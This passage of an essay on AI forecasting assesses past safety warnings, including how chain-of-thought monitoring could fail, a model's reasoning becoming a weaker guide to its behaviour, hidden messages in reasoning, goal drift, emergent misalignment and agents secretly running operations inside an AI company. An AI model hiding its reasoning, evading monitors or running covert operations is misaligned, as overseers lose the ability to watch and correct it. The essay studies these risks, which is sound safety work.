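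There is no public sign that the 2025 warning changed how OpenAI tested its agents, but the attack led to proposals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst cases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does during internal work. It presents these as a response to Astra's skill at hacking and does not mention the attack.

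### Reasoning that people can read

The third warning was about chain-of-thought monitoring, which depends on the reasoning a model writes out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) explained why such monitoring works and why it might stop working.

A transformer has many layers, and as it produces each token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from a high layer can get back to a lower one only through the text the model has already written. So if a task needs enough sequential steps, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, which is a much weaker guarantee that the reasoning will appear.

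Korbak and colleagues named four things that could make the reasoning less informative. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer might make the text drift from readable English, as experiments in 2020 and 2022 had suggested. Developers might train the reasoning itself to look good. They might also do this by accident, because rewarding answers that look good changes the same weights that produce the reasoning. A new architecture might let a model reason at length without words. Korbak and colleagues added that more advanced models might learn to hide their reasoning deliberately.

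In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than its predecessor's. OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

Of the three cases, this is the clearest successful prediction. The warning came 14 months beforehand and covered what developers should measure. But it does not show that anyone saw what experts had missed, because by July 2025 the people who studied written reasoning were close to a consensus that it was fragile. The paper was endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton, among others, and had about 40 authors, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Victoria Krakovna, who rated Gauthier's assumptions in 2018.

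Korbak and colleagues may also have correctly predicted the decline but not its cause. OpenAI's overview does not attribute the decline to any of their four threats. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes alarm over reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. That would be the fourth threat. However, the alarmed experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, and did not necessarily think that it had made Astra harder to monitor.

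Research changed after this warning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cited it three months later and proposed two easy-to-run measures, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) set out how a developer might use such monitoring in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The argument depends on the most advanced systems continuing to resemble language models with readable reasoning. The roadmap stated this assumption and linked to prediction markets where people could bet on the assumptions behind it. These markets are much like RAND's signposts, since a falling price would indicate that bettors thought an assumption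 was less likely to hold.

Korbak and colleagues had also asked developers to publish measurements of how well people can monitor their models, and OpenAI's overview reports such a result. That did not prevent the decline, because a company can measure a loss and still release the model. No funder appears to have announced a budget change because of any of the three warnings or surprises.

### Getting the speed wrong

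Experts also tend to underestimate how quickly AI improves, though this is not necessarily further evidence that they overlook problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute learned that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 33 per cent.

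A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. If the 15 are a random sample of similar problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate of about 12 to 62 per cent. But the institute had already found that experts underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, so the underestimate here was probably more than bad luck.

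Other forecasters have done better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the median forecast in its previous survey was about right on benchmarks for 2025, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Those forecasters mostly expected human-level AI fairly soon, which may be why they did not underestimate the benchmarks.

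A forecaster who predicts 14 per cent when the answer is 33 has misjudged a question she was already considering, and she can correct the mistake by looking at recent scores. An omission can't be corrected this way because there is no forecast to adjust. Somebody who had predicted every benchmark score of 2025 perfectly would still have had no reason to expect that training a model on insecure code could turn it against humans. If progress is faster than expected, a laboratory should bring forward the work on its list, but that won't add the research the list is missing.

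The two mistakes can still combine. Shah and colleagues deferred goal drift because they thought the ability it depends on was weak, so a sensible delay could become dangerous if that ability improves faster than they expected. If five years of progress happen in one year, an assumption that planners had called safe may fail while the plan is still in force.

### Warnings that have not come true

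These three cases make warnings look more reliable than they are, because the predicted problem arose in each one. The next table lists five warnings that have not come true and the conditions that would have to hold before anyone could call them wrong.

| Warning | Condition | Has the condition held? |
|---|---|---|
| People would use GPT-2 to mass-produce deceptive text | OpenAI releases the full model | Yes, since November 2019 |
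| Training on outcomes will make written reasoning unreadable | Much more training of this kind | Probably, though nobody said how much |
| Models will hide messages in ordinary-looking reasoning | They are able to and have a reason to | Partly |
| A model's goals will shift as it reasons after training | It can form powerful new concepts after training | Unclear |
| Agents will be able to run secretly inside an AI company for long periods | Six months pass from August 2026 | No |

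The warning about GPT-2, an early language model, comes closest to being a clear false alarm. OpenAI at first withheld the full version because it feared misuse, including fake news and spam. When it released the model nine months later, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People have since used much stronger models for spam and propaganda, so the warning may have been wrong about GPT-2 but right about later models. OpenAI could have made the warning easier to judge by stating how capable a model would have to be to cause these harms.

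The evidence on unreadable reasoning is mixed. METR's investigators could follow much of what the OpenAI agents had written in July 2026 but were unsure what some passages meant. Korbak and colleagues had warned that training could make the text unreadable but had not said how much training it would take, so nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or only early.

OpenAI looked for hidden messages in Astra's reasoning and says it has seen no evidence of them. Motwani's experiment had shown that models can send hidden messages when asked to, which doesn't mean they will do so unasked. Hidden messages may also have been of little use to Astra. OpenAI says it has worked to preserve readable reasoning, so the warning may have helped to prevent the problem. Because a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm, a fair count has to record how people responded to each warning.

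In the last warning, Cotra says she thinks the most advanced agents will probably be capable of setting up and sustaining a hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. Unlike the other warnings, hers has a deadline. However, it is about what agents could do, and a company might see no such operation either because its agents were incapable of it or because they never tried. Somebody would have to test the ability directly to find out whether she was right.

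### Who should get the credit?

Researchers identified none of these problems through a premortem, a list of assumptions, a contest or a structured hazard analysis. The warning about written reasoning came from experiments and from reasoning about how transformers work. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment after getting an unexpected answer in an unrelated project. The classification by Hammond and colleagues is the best candidate for a formal method, but the idea that agents might collude was already in the papers they were classifying.

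This is only weak evidence against formal methods, because few people seem to use them on AI safety agendas. To illustrate with invented figures, if audits made up one twentieth of the effort to find new problems and were as productive as the rest, the chance that none of three discoveries came from an audit would be 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. Laboratories may also have foreseen one of these problems in premortems they never published, whereas researchers usually publish successful experiments.

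An advocate of formal methods could reply that listing assumptions would have exposed emergent misalignment. Developers assumed that training a model on one task would mainly affect that task, and an auditor could have written this down and asked what would follow if it were false. This is plausible, but it relies on hindsight. Only a trial limited to information from before a cut-off date could show whether auditors would have thought of it.

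A more modest use of formal methods would be to organise experiments. A laboratory could train one copy of a model on each of 20 narrow tasks and measure the same eight behaviours in every copy, for 160 checks. The results would form a grid like the maps of the research field, but with test results instead of published papers, and nobody would have to predict which combination of task and behaviour was dangerous. The grid would still miss any behaviour that nobody had chosen to measure. Betley's team found its result because it had asked its models a broad question about their values while studying something else.
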